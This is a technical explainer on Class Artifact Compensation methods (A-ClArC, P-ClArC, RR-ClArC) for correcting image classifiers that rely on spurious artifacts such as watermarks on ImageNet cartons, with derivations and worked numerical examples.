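# Class Artifact Compensation: fine-tuning image classifiers with artifact concept directions

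## How a classifier comes to rely on an artifact, and how the artifact becomes a direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for repairing a trained image classifier that relies on an artifact. An artifact is a feature that accompanies one class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark on the photographs of one class or a brightness shift in the X-rays of one age group. ClArC methods represent the artifact as a direction in the network's internal activations. They then fine-tune the network, or adjust its activations while it runs, so that the class scores depend less on that direction.

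### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Researchers pretrain many image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the class "carton", many training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the characters name carton factories or people to contact there. The watermarks therefore probably come from the web pages that supplied the images.

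Training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions match the labels. Both cardboard edges and Chinese characters predict "carton", and nothing in the procedure favors the cardboard. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trace shortcuts to unintended features in the data that correlate with the class, and to training that rewards any feature that separates the classes, whether or not it is part of what makes something a carton. More data does not prevent this by itself. Li and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, a model that learns from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, and adding a watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 percentage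 points.

In their main test, they laid a transparent watermark over every image in ImageNet's validation set. Its characters mean "shortcut", so the wording differed from the factory names. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The network classified a watermarked goldfish as a carton. On real cartons, its accuracy rose by 40 points from 48%.

The carton shortcut can't explain all of the 26.7-point fall, though. Averaged over all validation images, the probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by about 7.6 percentage points, which is a lot for one class in a thousand but too little to account for the fall. Some of the rest may come from characters covering the object, and some probably comes from other classes that respond to the characters. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) put random Chinese characters on 998 ImageNet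 pictures and measured, in 20 pretrained networks, how well each class score distinguished the marked copies from the originals. "Monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded too, and in GoogLeNet, an older Google network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were susceptible.

Ordinary test accuracy rarely reveals that a classifier relies on an artifact, because the training and test images usually come from a random split of one collection. An artifact that accompanies a class in the training images also accompanies it in the test images, so a rule based on the artifact scores as well as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images with the same layout but falls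 to chance when the positions vary.

Cartons are an odd case here because none of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark. Anyone who checks that class can therefore see a symptom, since ResNet-50 reaches 48% accuracy on it, against 76% overall. But few would check, because raising carton accuracy to 76% would raise the overall figure by only about 0.03 points.

This behavior is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) borrowed the phrase from psychology and applied it to classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their best-known example uses PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in which about one fifth of the horse pictures carry a small source tag.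 An older type of classifier, built on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of local image patches), relied mainly on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" decision weakened sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A deep neural network with excellent accuracy on the same benchmark responded to the horse and rider instead, but both models had good test scores.

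### From an artifact to a vector

An image classifier is a chain of layers, and one can cut the chain after any layer $l$. The layers up to the cut form the feature extractor $a$, and the layers after it form the head $\tilde f$, so that

$$f(x) = \tilde f(a(x)).$$

For an image $x$, the feature extractor computes $m$ numbers called activations, one for each neuron of layer $l$. Each image becomes a point in $m$-dimensional space, and the head computes class scores from that point. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of values, one per image region. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) split their networks after the last convolutional layer. When they estimate the artifact's direction, they keep only the largest value in each grid, which leaves one number per filter.

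The gradient $\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))$ is a list of $m$ slopes. Each slope tells how fast a chosen class score rises when one activation rises slightly and the others stay put. For a step that changes many activations at once, in the proportions of some vector $h$, the slope is the dot product

$$\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h.$$

If $h$ stands for "more watermark", this number measures how strongly the watermark raises or lowers the "carton" score for that image.

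A concept activation vector (CAV) can serve as such an $h$. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs to explain networks rather than to repair them, using the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" as an example. The method runs a set of images with the concept and a set without it through the feature extractor, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes $w \cdot a(x) + b$ and decides by the sign. Its boundary is a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the CAV is the weight vector $w$, which is perpendicular to that surface. A single neuron would be a cruder choice, since a network can spread its response to a watermark over many neurons that also respond to other things.

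In ClArC the concept is the artifact, and each image needs an artifact label $t$, which is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 if it does not. The goal is to find the artifact direction, which is the change in activations when the artifact appears on an otherwise identical image. A CAV estimates that direction by comparing different images with and without the artifact. The weight vector of a linear classifier (a regression CAV) can be a poor estimate, so later work uses the pattern-CAV instead, which is computed from the covariance between activations and artifact labels.

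The choice of images matters as much as the formula. Suppose someone compares watermarked cartons with clean photographs of everything else in ImageNet. The two groups differ in cardboard as well as watermarks, and a linear classifier will use both differences. The resulting vector points partly toward "carton", and a network made insensitive to it would lose some of its ability to recognize cartons. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, therefore advise taking both groups from one class, so that cardboard is equally present in both and cancels out. Dreyer and colleagues do the same, computing every CAV within the biased class, the one that the artifact accompanies.

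This works only if both groups are representative of the class, and real data may not meet that condition. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that carton images often also have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom-right corner. If this text tends to occur with the central watermark, a CAV for the watermark will pick up some of the text too. That would be harmless here, but not if the task needed the co-occurring feature.

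### Measuring the reliance

Kim and colleagues turned the slope along a CAV into a summary figure, the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"). In their version it is the share of a class's images for which the slope is positive. Dreyer and colleagues count over the images that contain the artifact, a set they write as $\mathcal X_{\text{bias}}$:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal X_{\text{bias}} : \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h > 0\}|}{|\mathcal X_{\text{bias}}|}.$$

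If moving along the CAV raises the class score for 90 of 100 watermarked images, the TCAV score is 0.9. A correction aims for a TCAV score of 0.5, which means no consistent effect. A TCAV score below 0.5 means the artifact usually lowers the class score, as shirt collars do for "blond" in a set of celebrity portraits where many of the collars belong to dark-haired men in suits.

The score uses only the sign of each slope, so it is more informative alongside the slopes' sizes. A network whose slopes are all positive but tiny gets 1.0, while one with large slopes split evenly between positive and negative gets 0.5. The CAV may also be meaningless, because any two sets of images yield one, even random sets. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure with different random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and accepting a concept only if its scores differ significantly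 from 0.5.

Accuracy still has to be the main test, and measuring it requires a clean test set without artifacts and a biased one in which every image has an artifact, whatever its class. In the biased set the artifact no longer helps predict the class, so a network that relies on it makes mistakes. ImageNet's validation set and Li and colleagues' watermarked copy of it come close to being such a pair. Dreyer and colleagues build the biased set in the same way when they insert the artifacts themselves. For collars, which occur naturally, they had to select test portraits that already show one, and those portraits may differ from the rest in other ways.

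A successful correction raises accuracy on the biased set. It may also lower accuracy on the clean set, because the CAV can overlap with directions that carry useful information. The clean-accuracy loss is this drop relative to the uncorrected network.

### Where artifact labels come from

Someone can label each image in the biased class by whether it contains the artifact. This is far less work than drawing the pixel-by-pixel outlines that some other correction methods need, and it also works for artifacts that have no outline, such as a change in brightness across the whole image. However, someone must already know what to look for.

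Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced along with the horse example, helps with both problems. It first computes a heatmap for every image of a class using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the image's class score backward through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share of the score. SpRAy then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it and derives a few coordinates per image from the resulting graph (using the leading eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix). An ordinary clustering algorithm groups the images by these coordinates, and a person inspects a few members of each group and labels the group as a whole.

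On the horse photographs, this produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags on upright pictures, and source tags on wide ones. It also showed that the researchers' deep network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which they had missed when they went through heatmaps by hand. SpRAy also revealed that VGG-16, a 16-layer network that comes with the PyTorch library, used a watermark to recognize cartons.

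SpRAy groups images by how the network reached its decision, so a watermarked carton that the network recognized by its cardboard can end up among the clean images, which introduces errors into the artifact labels. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when one group is very small.

### Correcting the trained network

Once the watermarked images are labeled, one could delete them and retrain the network. Dreyer and colleagues object that cleaning the data either shrinks the training set or takes an impractical amount of labor, and that the network must then be fully retrained. For cartons, deletion would remove a good part of the class. Full retraining can also take much longer than a correction. They had trained their networks for 100 passes through a set of hand X-rays and 150 passes through a set of skin photographs, and they ran each correction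 for 10 passes. Many users of a pretrained network also have neither the original data nor the hardware to repeat the training.

ClArC fine-tunes the head but freezes the feature extractor, because otherwise the artifact's direction could shift and the CAV would no longer match it. The activations therefore still register the watermark even when the corrected head has stopped using it, a drawback that retraining on clean data would avoid. If someone attaches a new head for another task, that head can come to rely on the watermark too. Bykov and colleagues observed this when they reused DenseNet-161, another ImageNet network, on a different set of object photographs. Leaving out just the 0.5% of its features that were most sensitive to Chinese characters considerably reduced the new classifier's dependence on the characters.

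Christopher Anders and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Technical University of Berlin proposed ClArC in a 2019 preprint, which became a journal article in 2022. Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation* lists three steps: identify an artifact, model it, and change the classifier to compensate. The 2022 article has two versions of the last step. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) fine-tunes the head while adding the artifact to the activations of all classes. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) fixes the activation along the CAV at its average on clean samples and needs no fine-tuning. Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), presented by Dreyer and colleagues at AAAI 2024, fine-tunes the head with a penalty on the output's gradient along the CAV. Reactive ClArC, also from 2024, applies P-ClArC's projection only under certain conditions, to limit harm to the network's other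 predictions.

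## Augmentative ClArC: adding the artifact to every class

If a watermark appears only on cartons, a classifier can use it to recognize them. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) leaves the watermark on cartons and adds it to the other classes. Once goldfish, brooms and cartons all have the watermark, it no longer helps the head tell them apart, and fine-tuning should make the head rely more on cardboard.

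One could add a watermark to images with image-editing software. An artifact like the difference between two X-ray machines is much harder to add because nobody knows how to draw it. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate the artifact from labeled examples. Their artifact model is a function $h$ that takes a sample and returns an approximation of the same sample with the artifact. The function can work on pixels or on the activations of any layer.

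### Two artifact models

The simpler artifact model adds a fixed vector:

$$h(x) = x + v, \qquad v = \bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-}.$$

Here $x$ is a list of pixel values or activations, $\bar x^{+}$ is the average over samples with the artifact, and $\bar x^{-}$ is the average over samples without it. If all the samples come from one class and the watermark is always in the same place, $v$ is close to the watermark, but if its position varies, $v$ is blurred.

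This $v$ is the same as the pattern-CAV. Delzer and Bender compute the pattern-CAV by dividing the covariance by the variance of the artifact labels, and when the labels are 0 or 1, the result is exactly the difference between the two averages.

The additive model treats all samples alike, including those that already have the artifact, which end up with a double dose. The CAV version avoids this:

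$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z.$$

In this formula $v$ is a CAV scaled to length 1, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $z$ is the average of the artifact samples. The dot product $v^\top x$ measures how far the sample extends along the CAV, and $vv^\top x$ is that part of the sample written as a vector. The formula takes this part out and puts in the corresponding part of $z$. The same thing is easier to read as

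$$h(x) = x + (v^\top z - v^\top x)\,v.$$

So the model still adds a multiple of the CAV, but the multiple now depends on the sample. Dreyer and colleagues write the method this way, with a perturbation strength $\gamma(x)$ in place of the bracket. (They use the letter $h$ for the CAV itself, as in the slope and TCAV formulas, whereas here $h$ is a function.)

In a layer with two neurons, an image with activations $(3, 1)$ has a component of $0.6 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2.6$ along the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the average component of artifact samples is 5, the model adds 2.4 times the CAV, which gives $(4.44, 2.92)$. An image that already has the artifact, with a component of 5.5, moves 0.5 in the opposite direction. Both images then have a component of 5, so applying the function again doesn't change them.

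Many other functions would also bring the component to 5. The supplement to *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), the paper that introduced Reactive ClArC, derives this one as the smallest change that does so. It looks for the point $p$ that minimizes $\tfrac12\lVert p - x\rVert^2$ subject to $v^\top(p - z) = 0$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = x - \lambda v$, and the constraint then fixes $\lambda$:

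$$p = x - \frac{v^\top (x - z)}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

With a CAV of length 1 this is the formula above. Everything perpendicular to the CAV stays as it was.

The derivation in the supplement covers several artifacts at once, using a matrix $V$ with one CAV per column. The fraction becomes $(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(x - z)$, where the inverse accounts for any overlap between the CAVs. Correcting for one artifact after another would give a different result unless the CAVs were perpendicular, because a step along the second CAV would change the component along the first.

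The length of the CAV is easy to get wrong in practice. DetoxAI, a software toolkit that includes ClArC, attaches the formula to a chosen layer of a PyTorch network as a forward hook, a function that runs after the layer and replaces its output. The hook computes $vv^\top(x - z)$ without dividing by $v^\top v$, so a CAV of length 2 would produce four times the intended change. The hook also flattens the layer's output into a single list, so the CAV needs one entry for every activation. In a convolutional layer, such a CAV would represent the artifact's position as well as its appearance, which suits a watermark in the middle of the picture much better than a collar or a pen mark, whose position varies.

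Unlike simple addition, the CAV version gives every treated sample the same component along the CAV, so it loses any information that component held about the sample. Suppose the CAV for the Chinese watermark overlaps with the direction for printed text in general. The replacement then partly removes the difference between cartons with and without text on them, which adding a fixed vector would have kept. If the CAV is the mean difference scaled to length 1, the two versions make the same change on average to clean images of the biased class, but only addition keeps the images' variation along the CAV.

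### The fine-tuning procedure

With an artifact model in hand, the procedure is short.

1. Choose a layer $l$ and obtain artifact labels for a representative set of images from the biased class. Some must have the artifact and some must not, or there is nothing to compare.
2. Run these images through the feature extractor and compute $v$ and $z$.
3. Insert $h$ after layer $l$ as an extra module, and freeze layer $l$ and everything before it.
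4. Go through training images of all classes. Apply $h$ to each image's activations with probability $p$, pass the result to the head, and update the head's weights with the usual classification loss.

The class labels stay the same, so a broom image with the carton watermark added to its activations is still labeled "broom". The loss penalizes the head for predicting "carton". Step 4 needs no artifact labels because it treats all images the same way, and nobody has to check the other 999 classes for watermarks.

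Fine-tuning costs about as much time per image as ordinary training, because the added module does almost no work.

The choice of layer matters because a linear formula can add an artifact correctly only if the artifact shifts the activations in roughly the same way on every image. Brightening the whole image shifts the pixels this way until they reach their maximum value. The effect of written characters on a pixel depends on its original value, so they don't produce a consistent shift, and neither does a tint that covers only the object. For example, Delzer and Bender use a version of MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, in which half of the zeros are red and the rest of the digits are white. Adding the mean difference between red and white zeros removes green and blue in the shape of an average zero, so it reddens a white "7" only where its strokes cross that shape.

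Delzer and Bender note that deeper layers often separate high-level concepts better, but some concepts are easier to capture in shallow layers. Dreyer and colleagues use the last convolutional layer throughout and say that which layer is best is an open question.

### Projective ClArC: the same formula with a clean average

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the same formula as Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) but sets $z$ to the average of the clean samples. In the two-neuron example, if clean samples average 2 along the CAV, P-ClArC changes $(3, 1)$ to $(2.64, 0.52)$. Delzer and Bender point out that the choice of $z$ is the only mathematical difference between the two methods. However, A-ClArC needs fine-tuning, while P-ClArC usually doesn't.

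A made-up network with two classes shows why. Suppose it predicts class A when the number

$$D = s + 3t$$

is positive, and class B otherwise. Here $s$ is the evidence from the object's shape, typically $+2$ for class A and $-2$ for class B, and $t$ is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is not. In the training data only class A has the artifact, so the term $3t$ never causes a mistake. It causes one when the artifact turns up on an object of class B, where $D = -2 + 3 = 1$ and the network predicts A.

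P-ClArC sets $t$ to 0 for every image, which leaves $D = s$. This is correct for both classes, and the head needs no change because it already classified clean images correctly and every image now resembles a clean one. A-ClArC sets $t$ to 1 for every image, which gives $D = s + 3$. The network then assigns typical objects of both classes to A until fine-tuning changes the head.

The argument for P-ClArC depends on how the artifact is distributed across classes. Delzer and Bender describe the original setting as one where the artifact appears in only one class, so the biased network and an ideal one agree on all clean images. If the artifact is common in one class and rare in another, its absence can also be a cue. The biased network may then misclassify clean images, and P-ClArC may need fine-tuning too.

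P-ClArC also stays active whenever the network runs, so it changes clean images too. *Reactive Model Correction* criticizes post-hoc corrections of this kind because they shift the distribution of activations everywhere and often lower accuracy. P-ClArC preserves accuracy on clean images only if the CAV is roughly perpendicular to the features that the task needs. Delzer and Bender doubt that this holds for small datasets or for networks that mix many features in the same activations.

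Delzer and Bender left A-ClArC out of their comparison partly because it was so similar to P-ClArC. Also, some of their experiments used features such as gender or a color cast, where the choice of which value to call "the artifact" is arbitrary. If red is the artifact and blue is clean, A-ClArC makes everything red and P-ClArC makes everything blue, and swapping the labels reverses which method does which.

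### How often to add the artifact

Adding the artifact to every training image ($p = 1$) does not remove the head's dependence on it, even though every image then has the same component along the CAV and the head can't use that component to tell images apart.

In the made-up network, $D = s + 3t$ with $t = 1$ for every image, and fine-tuning has to remove the surplus 3. It can reduce the weight on $t$ from 3 to 0, which is the intended repair, or it can keep the weight and subtract a constant, giving $D = s + 3t - 3$. As long as $t$ is always 1, both heads and any mixture of the two give identical outputs and losses, because the weight along the CAV acts as part of the bias term (the constant that a layer adds to its output). How fine-tuning splits the adjustment between the weight and the constant depends on incidental factors such as the scale of the activations.

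Removing the added module reveals the difference. The head that only subtracted a constant then gives a clean object of class A $D = 2 + 0 - 3 = -1$, and the network classifies it as B, which is worse than before the correction. With $p = 1$, the module therefore has to stay in place at test time and add the artifact to every image the network classifies. A-ClArC then has little advantage over a fine-tuned P-ClArC. If the head is a single linear layer, the two differ by a constant that the bias term can absorb.

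When $p$ is below 1, the head is trained on images with and without the artifact and must classify both correctly. It can no longer compensate for the artifact by subtracting a constant, and the module can be removed after fine-tuning. However, some of the correlation between artifact and class remains.

Suppose that classes A and B are equally large, and that 20% of class A and none of class B has the artifact. Applying $h$ to a random half of all images adds the artifact to half of the clean images in each class. The share with the artifact rises to $20 + 0.5 \cdot 80 = 60\%$ in class A and to 50% in class B, so the artifact is still slightly more common in class A. The table gives calculated figures, not experimental results, for a few cases, including one in which 90% of class A has the artifact. The last column is the ratio of the odds that an image belongs to class A if it has the artifact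 to the odds if it doesn't, so 1 means that the artifact is uninformative.

| Artifact in class A at the start | Treatment | Class A afterwards | Class B afterwards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 20% | 0% | infinite |
| 20% | half of all images | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 90% of all images | 92% | 90% | 1.28 |
| 20% | 20% of class B only | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 90% | half of all images | 95% | 50% | 19 |
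| 90% | 90% of all images | 99% | 90% | 11 |

When only a fifth of the class is affected, random application at 50% works fairly well, because an odds ratio of 1.5 is a weak cue compared with the object's shape. When nine tenths of the class is affected, much of the shortcut remains, and raising $p$ does not help much. Treatment adds the artifact to the same fraction of clean images in both classes, so clean images are still ten times as common in class B as in class A whatever $p$ is. A head can still treat a missing watermark as evidence against the carton class.

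Adding the artifact to 20% of class B and leaving class A alone removes the correlation completely. With more classes, one would add it to 20% of every class except A. This also requires knowing the share of affected images in the biased class, which the artifact labels from step 1 can estimate if they cover a random sample of the class. However, class B has only the artifact model's imitation, and if that differs from the real artifact in the activations, the head can still learn to associate the real one with class A.

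Another option is to add a weaker artifact rather than add it less often. DetoxAI's hook has a setting that scales the change to the activations. If A-ClArC ran with this setting at 0.5, a clean image's activations would move only halfway toward the artifact average. With a clean average of 2 and an artifact average of 5, treated images of other classes would end up around 3.5. Values near 5 would still occur mainly in the biased class, and a flexible head could still use them to predict that class. However, a half-strength artifact keeps the activations closer to those the head was trained on, which should reduce the harm to its other predictions.

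### Testing with the vector used for the correction

Anders and colleagues report that ClArC significantly reduced the reliance on artifacts in networks trained on datasets such as ImageNet. Measuring this reduction as a gain in accuracy requires test images from many classes that all have the artifact, and there may be hardly any outside the biased class. The artifact can instead be added to the activations of clean test samples by applying the artifact model, but the test is circular if that model contains the same CAV as the one used in fine-tuning.

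A good result on such a test shows that the head now ignores movement along the CAV. Whether it ignores the real watermark is a separate matter, because the CAV is only an estimate of the artifact direction. Let $d$ be the true artifact direction, scaled to length 1, and let $c = v^\top d$ be the cosine of the angle between it and the CAV. One can split $d$ into a part along the CAV and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it:

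$$d = c\,v + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert = \sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

If $g$ is the gradient of the class score, the head's response to the real artifact is

$$g \cdot d = c\,(g \cdot v) + g \cdot r.$$

Fine-tuning reduces $g \cdot v$, and the test measures the effect of $g \cdot v$. Neither involves $g \cdot r$.

The leftover response can be large. Suppose the gradient originally points exactly along the artifact direction, with a slope of 1, and the correction removes only its component along the CAV. The response to the real artifact is then $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between the CAV and the artifact direction. With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the response remains, and with a cosine of 0.6, 64% remains. In both cases, a test with the CAV would find no response. Dreyer and colleagues later measured this cosine for common kinds of CAV, and some fell below 0.6.

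Even a random vector, if used for both fine-tuning and testing, could produce an excellent score for a network that still relies fully on the watermark. One safeguard is to run the same test on the uncorrected network. If its accuracy hardly falls, the vector probably has little to do with the shortcut. But a large fall does not prove that the vector represents the watermark, because a vector that points toward cardboard would also push every image toward "carton". A-ClArC would then make the head robust to cardboard instead of the watermark.

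Anders and colleagues offer heatmaps as evidence in reply. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind SpRAy, to compare heatmaps of images containing the real artifact before and after the correction. After a successful correction, less of the class score traces back to the artifact's pixels. This evidence is not circular, because the real artifact passes through the whole network and the heatmaps are computed without the CAV.

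Such a comparison is weaker evidence than an accuracy figure, though. Heatmaps show where the score for particular images comes from, and a reader has to trust that those images are typical. They do not show how many watermarked brooms the network still classifies as cartons. They are also of little use for an artifact that covers the whole picture, such as a change in brightness, because relevance for the artifact and for the object then falls on the same pixels.

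Inserting the artifact into the test images is a more direct test of whether A-ClArC reduces reliance on it. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs, a brightness change to hand X-rays and a hidden message to the pixel values of skin photographs. The frozen feature extractor then produces the full change in activations that the real artifact causes, including the part that the CAV misses. On these artifacts and on the collars in celebrity portraits, A-ClArC raised accuracy on the biased test set in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, so it does reduce reliance on real artifacts. RR-ClArC raised accuracy further each time.

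Dreyer and colleagues see two drawbacks in A-ClArC. One is that it can't correct a single class. For example, it can't make a network ignore timestamps when recognizing a fish but keep using digits when recognizing a digital clock. Leaving clocks out of the treatment would only create a new correlation, since the artifact would then be common in every class except clocks.

The other drawback is that A-ClArC may unlearn the artifact only partly, because it reduces the head's sensitivity to the artifact indirectly. The loss measures whether the head classifies treated images correctly, and a head can do that without ignoring the artifact. In the made-up network, fine-tuning could triple the weight on shape, so that $D = 3s + 3t$. An object of class B with the artifact now gets $-6 + 3 = -3$, so the head classifies it correctly by a clear margin. The loss on such images is then small, so further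 training changes little and the weight on the artifact stays at 3.

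## Right-Reason ClArC: penalizing the gradient along the artifact direction

Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) is more direct than A-ClArC. It leaves the training examples unchanged and adds a loss term that penalizes the head's response to the artifact.

### The loss

Dreyer and colleagues measure this response by the slope along the CAV $h$, as the TCAV score does. They square the slope and add it to the usual classification loss:

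$$L(x) = L_{\text{class}}(x) + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\bigr)^2.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect depends on the length of the CAV, since doubling that length quadruples the penalty.

The formula comes from a simple demand: adding a little of the artifact should not change the output. For a step of size $\epsilon$ along the CAV, this means that $\tilde f(a(x) + \epsilon h) - \tilde f(a(x))$ should be zero. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting the step shrink gives the slope:

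$$\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\tilde f(a(x) + \epsilon h) - \tilde f(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h.$$

Squaring makes the penalty positive whether the artifact raises or lowers the score.

In the made-up network with $D = s + 3t$, the slope along the artifact is 3, so the penalty is 9 before multiplication by $\lambda$. Tripling the weight on shape or subtracting a constant doesn't change the penalty. Only a smaller weight on $t$ lowers it, and a weight of 1, for example, reduces it to 1.

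During fine-tuning, the feature extractor computes the activations for a batch of images, and the head computes the scores from them. A backward pass from the scores to layer $l$ gives the gradient, which is used to compute the penalty. A second backward pass computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to the head's weights. This extra pass takes some time. Once the CAV exists, the procedure needs no artifact labels.

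RR-ClArC leaves the correlation in the training data. Watermarks still appear only on cartons, so a head that uses them can still have a lower classification loss, and the penalty has to outweigh that benefit. Because the penalty squares the slope, its effect on training weakens as the slope shrinks, so the two terms usually balance at a small slope rather than at exactly zero.

### Why the feature extractor stays frozen

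Like A-ClArC, RR-ClArC freezes the feature extractor so that the artifact direction cannot drift away from the CAV. Delzer and Bender warn that this drift can undo the correction when someone fine-tunes a network with P-ClArC. Even if the direction stayed the same, an unfrozen network could lower the penalty while relying on the artifact as much as before. For example, it could multiply all activations by 10 and divide the head's weights on them by 10. The scores would stay the same, but the slope along the fixed CAV would fall to a tenth and the penalty to a hundredth. The watermark would move the activations ten times as far, so its effect on the scores would be unchanged.

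Dreyer and colleagues list the freeze as a limitation of their method and suggest that one could fine-tune the whole network afterward on clean data. This would not reintroduce the shortcut, but the old CAV would no longer be a reliable check for it.

### The ancestor: penalizing pixels

RR-ClArC adapts a method that works on pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked annotators' masks to do the job that the CAV does in RR-ClArC. Their method, RRR for short, takes a mask for each image, with $A_d = 1$ where pixel value $d$ should not matter and $A_d = 0$ elsewhere. The penalty for one image is

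$$\lambda_1 \sum_d \Bigl(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k \Bigr)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The method shrinks gradients in irrelevant places rather than enlarging them in relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Far from the decision boundary, it should often be small anyway. Ross and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the penalty and the classification loss have similar orders of magnitude.

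One of their tests used handwritten digits with a gray square in a random corner. In the training images the shade of the square encoded the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalizing the gradient on the squares overcame the problem.

In a smaller test, two rules separated the classes of 5-by-5-pixel images equally well: whether the four corners had the same color, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colors. The network learned the corner rule at every restart, but masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every training batch included some of the masked images. Under intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of both rules, so a penalty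 can leave a shortcut partly in place.

For a brightness shift, the mask has to cover the whole image, so the penalty discourages sensitivity to bones as much as to brightness. Ross and colleagues note that small gradients everywhere can help a network generalize, but such a penalty cannot single out the artifact. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, RRR was effective mainly for localized artifacts.

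A CAV makes the penalty much narrower than a mask does. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, so a CAV with one entry per filter defines a single direction in a 512-dimensional space, whereas a mask covers every pixel value under the watermark separately. The penalty still harms useful features that overlap with that direction, which *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls "collateral damage". Human masks can also be imprecise, so Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the masked features. For the same reason, a moderate $\lambda$ makes sense when the CAV is uncertain.

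### Many classes, one gradient

A network with $k$ classes has $k$ scores, each with its own slope $g_i$ along the CAV. Computing every slope separately would take $k$ backward passes, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Dreyer and colleagues instead combine the scores with a vector $m$, which has one entry per class, and take the gradient of the result:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \bigl(\nabla_a [m \cdot \tilde f(a(x))] \cdot h\bigr)^2 = \Bigl(\sum_i m_i g_i\Bigr)^2.$$

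Setting every entry of $m$ to 1 to correct all classes lets slopes of opposite sign cancel. Suppose the watermark raises the "carton" score with a slope of $+3$ and lowers the "broom" score with a slope of $-3$. The slopes sum to 0, so the penalty is 0, even though each unit of watermark changes the difference between the two scores by 6.

Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each entry to $+1$ or $-1$ at random for every image. With two classes, there are four equally likely outcomes.

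| Signs for "carton" and "broom" | Combined slope | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $+1, +1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $+1, -1$ | 6 | 36 |
| $-1, +1$ | $-6$ | 36 |
| $-1, -1$ | 0 | 0 |

The expected penalty is in general the sum of the squared slopes, here $9 + 9 = 18$, because the products of different classes' slopes are positive as often as negative and cancel on average. A single draw is noisy, but the noise averages out over the many images used in fine-tuning.

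Besides being prone to cancellation, the plain sum can be made zero without changing the network's predictions. Classifiers usually turn their scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to all logits can therefore change their gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. For example, if the average logit were subtracted from every logit, the logits would always sum to zero. The penalty with all entries of $m$ at 1 would then vanish for any CAV, but the network would classify watermarked brooms exactly as before.

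If the head is a single linear layer, the plain sum does not help at all under ordinary gradient descent. Let $w_i$ be the weights of class $i$, so that $g_i = w_i \cdot h$. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $w_i$ is

$$2\Bigl(\sum_j w_j \cdot h\Bigr) h,$$

which is the same vector for every class. Each update due to the penalty therefore changes all logits by the same amount, and the softmax ignores that.

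Random signs avoid this because their expected penalty is zero only if every slope is zero. They also penalize two slopes of $+3$, for which the expected penalty is also 18, even though the watermark then raises both scores equally and changes no prediction. This does little harm, because a linear head can remove such a shared slope without affecting its predictions.

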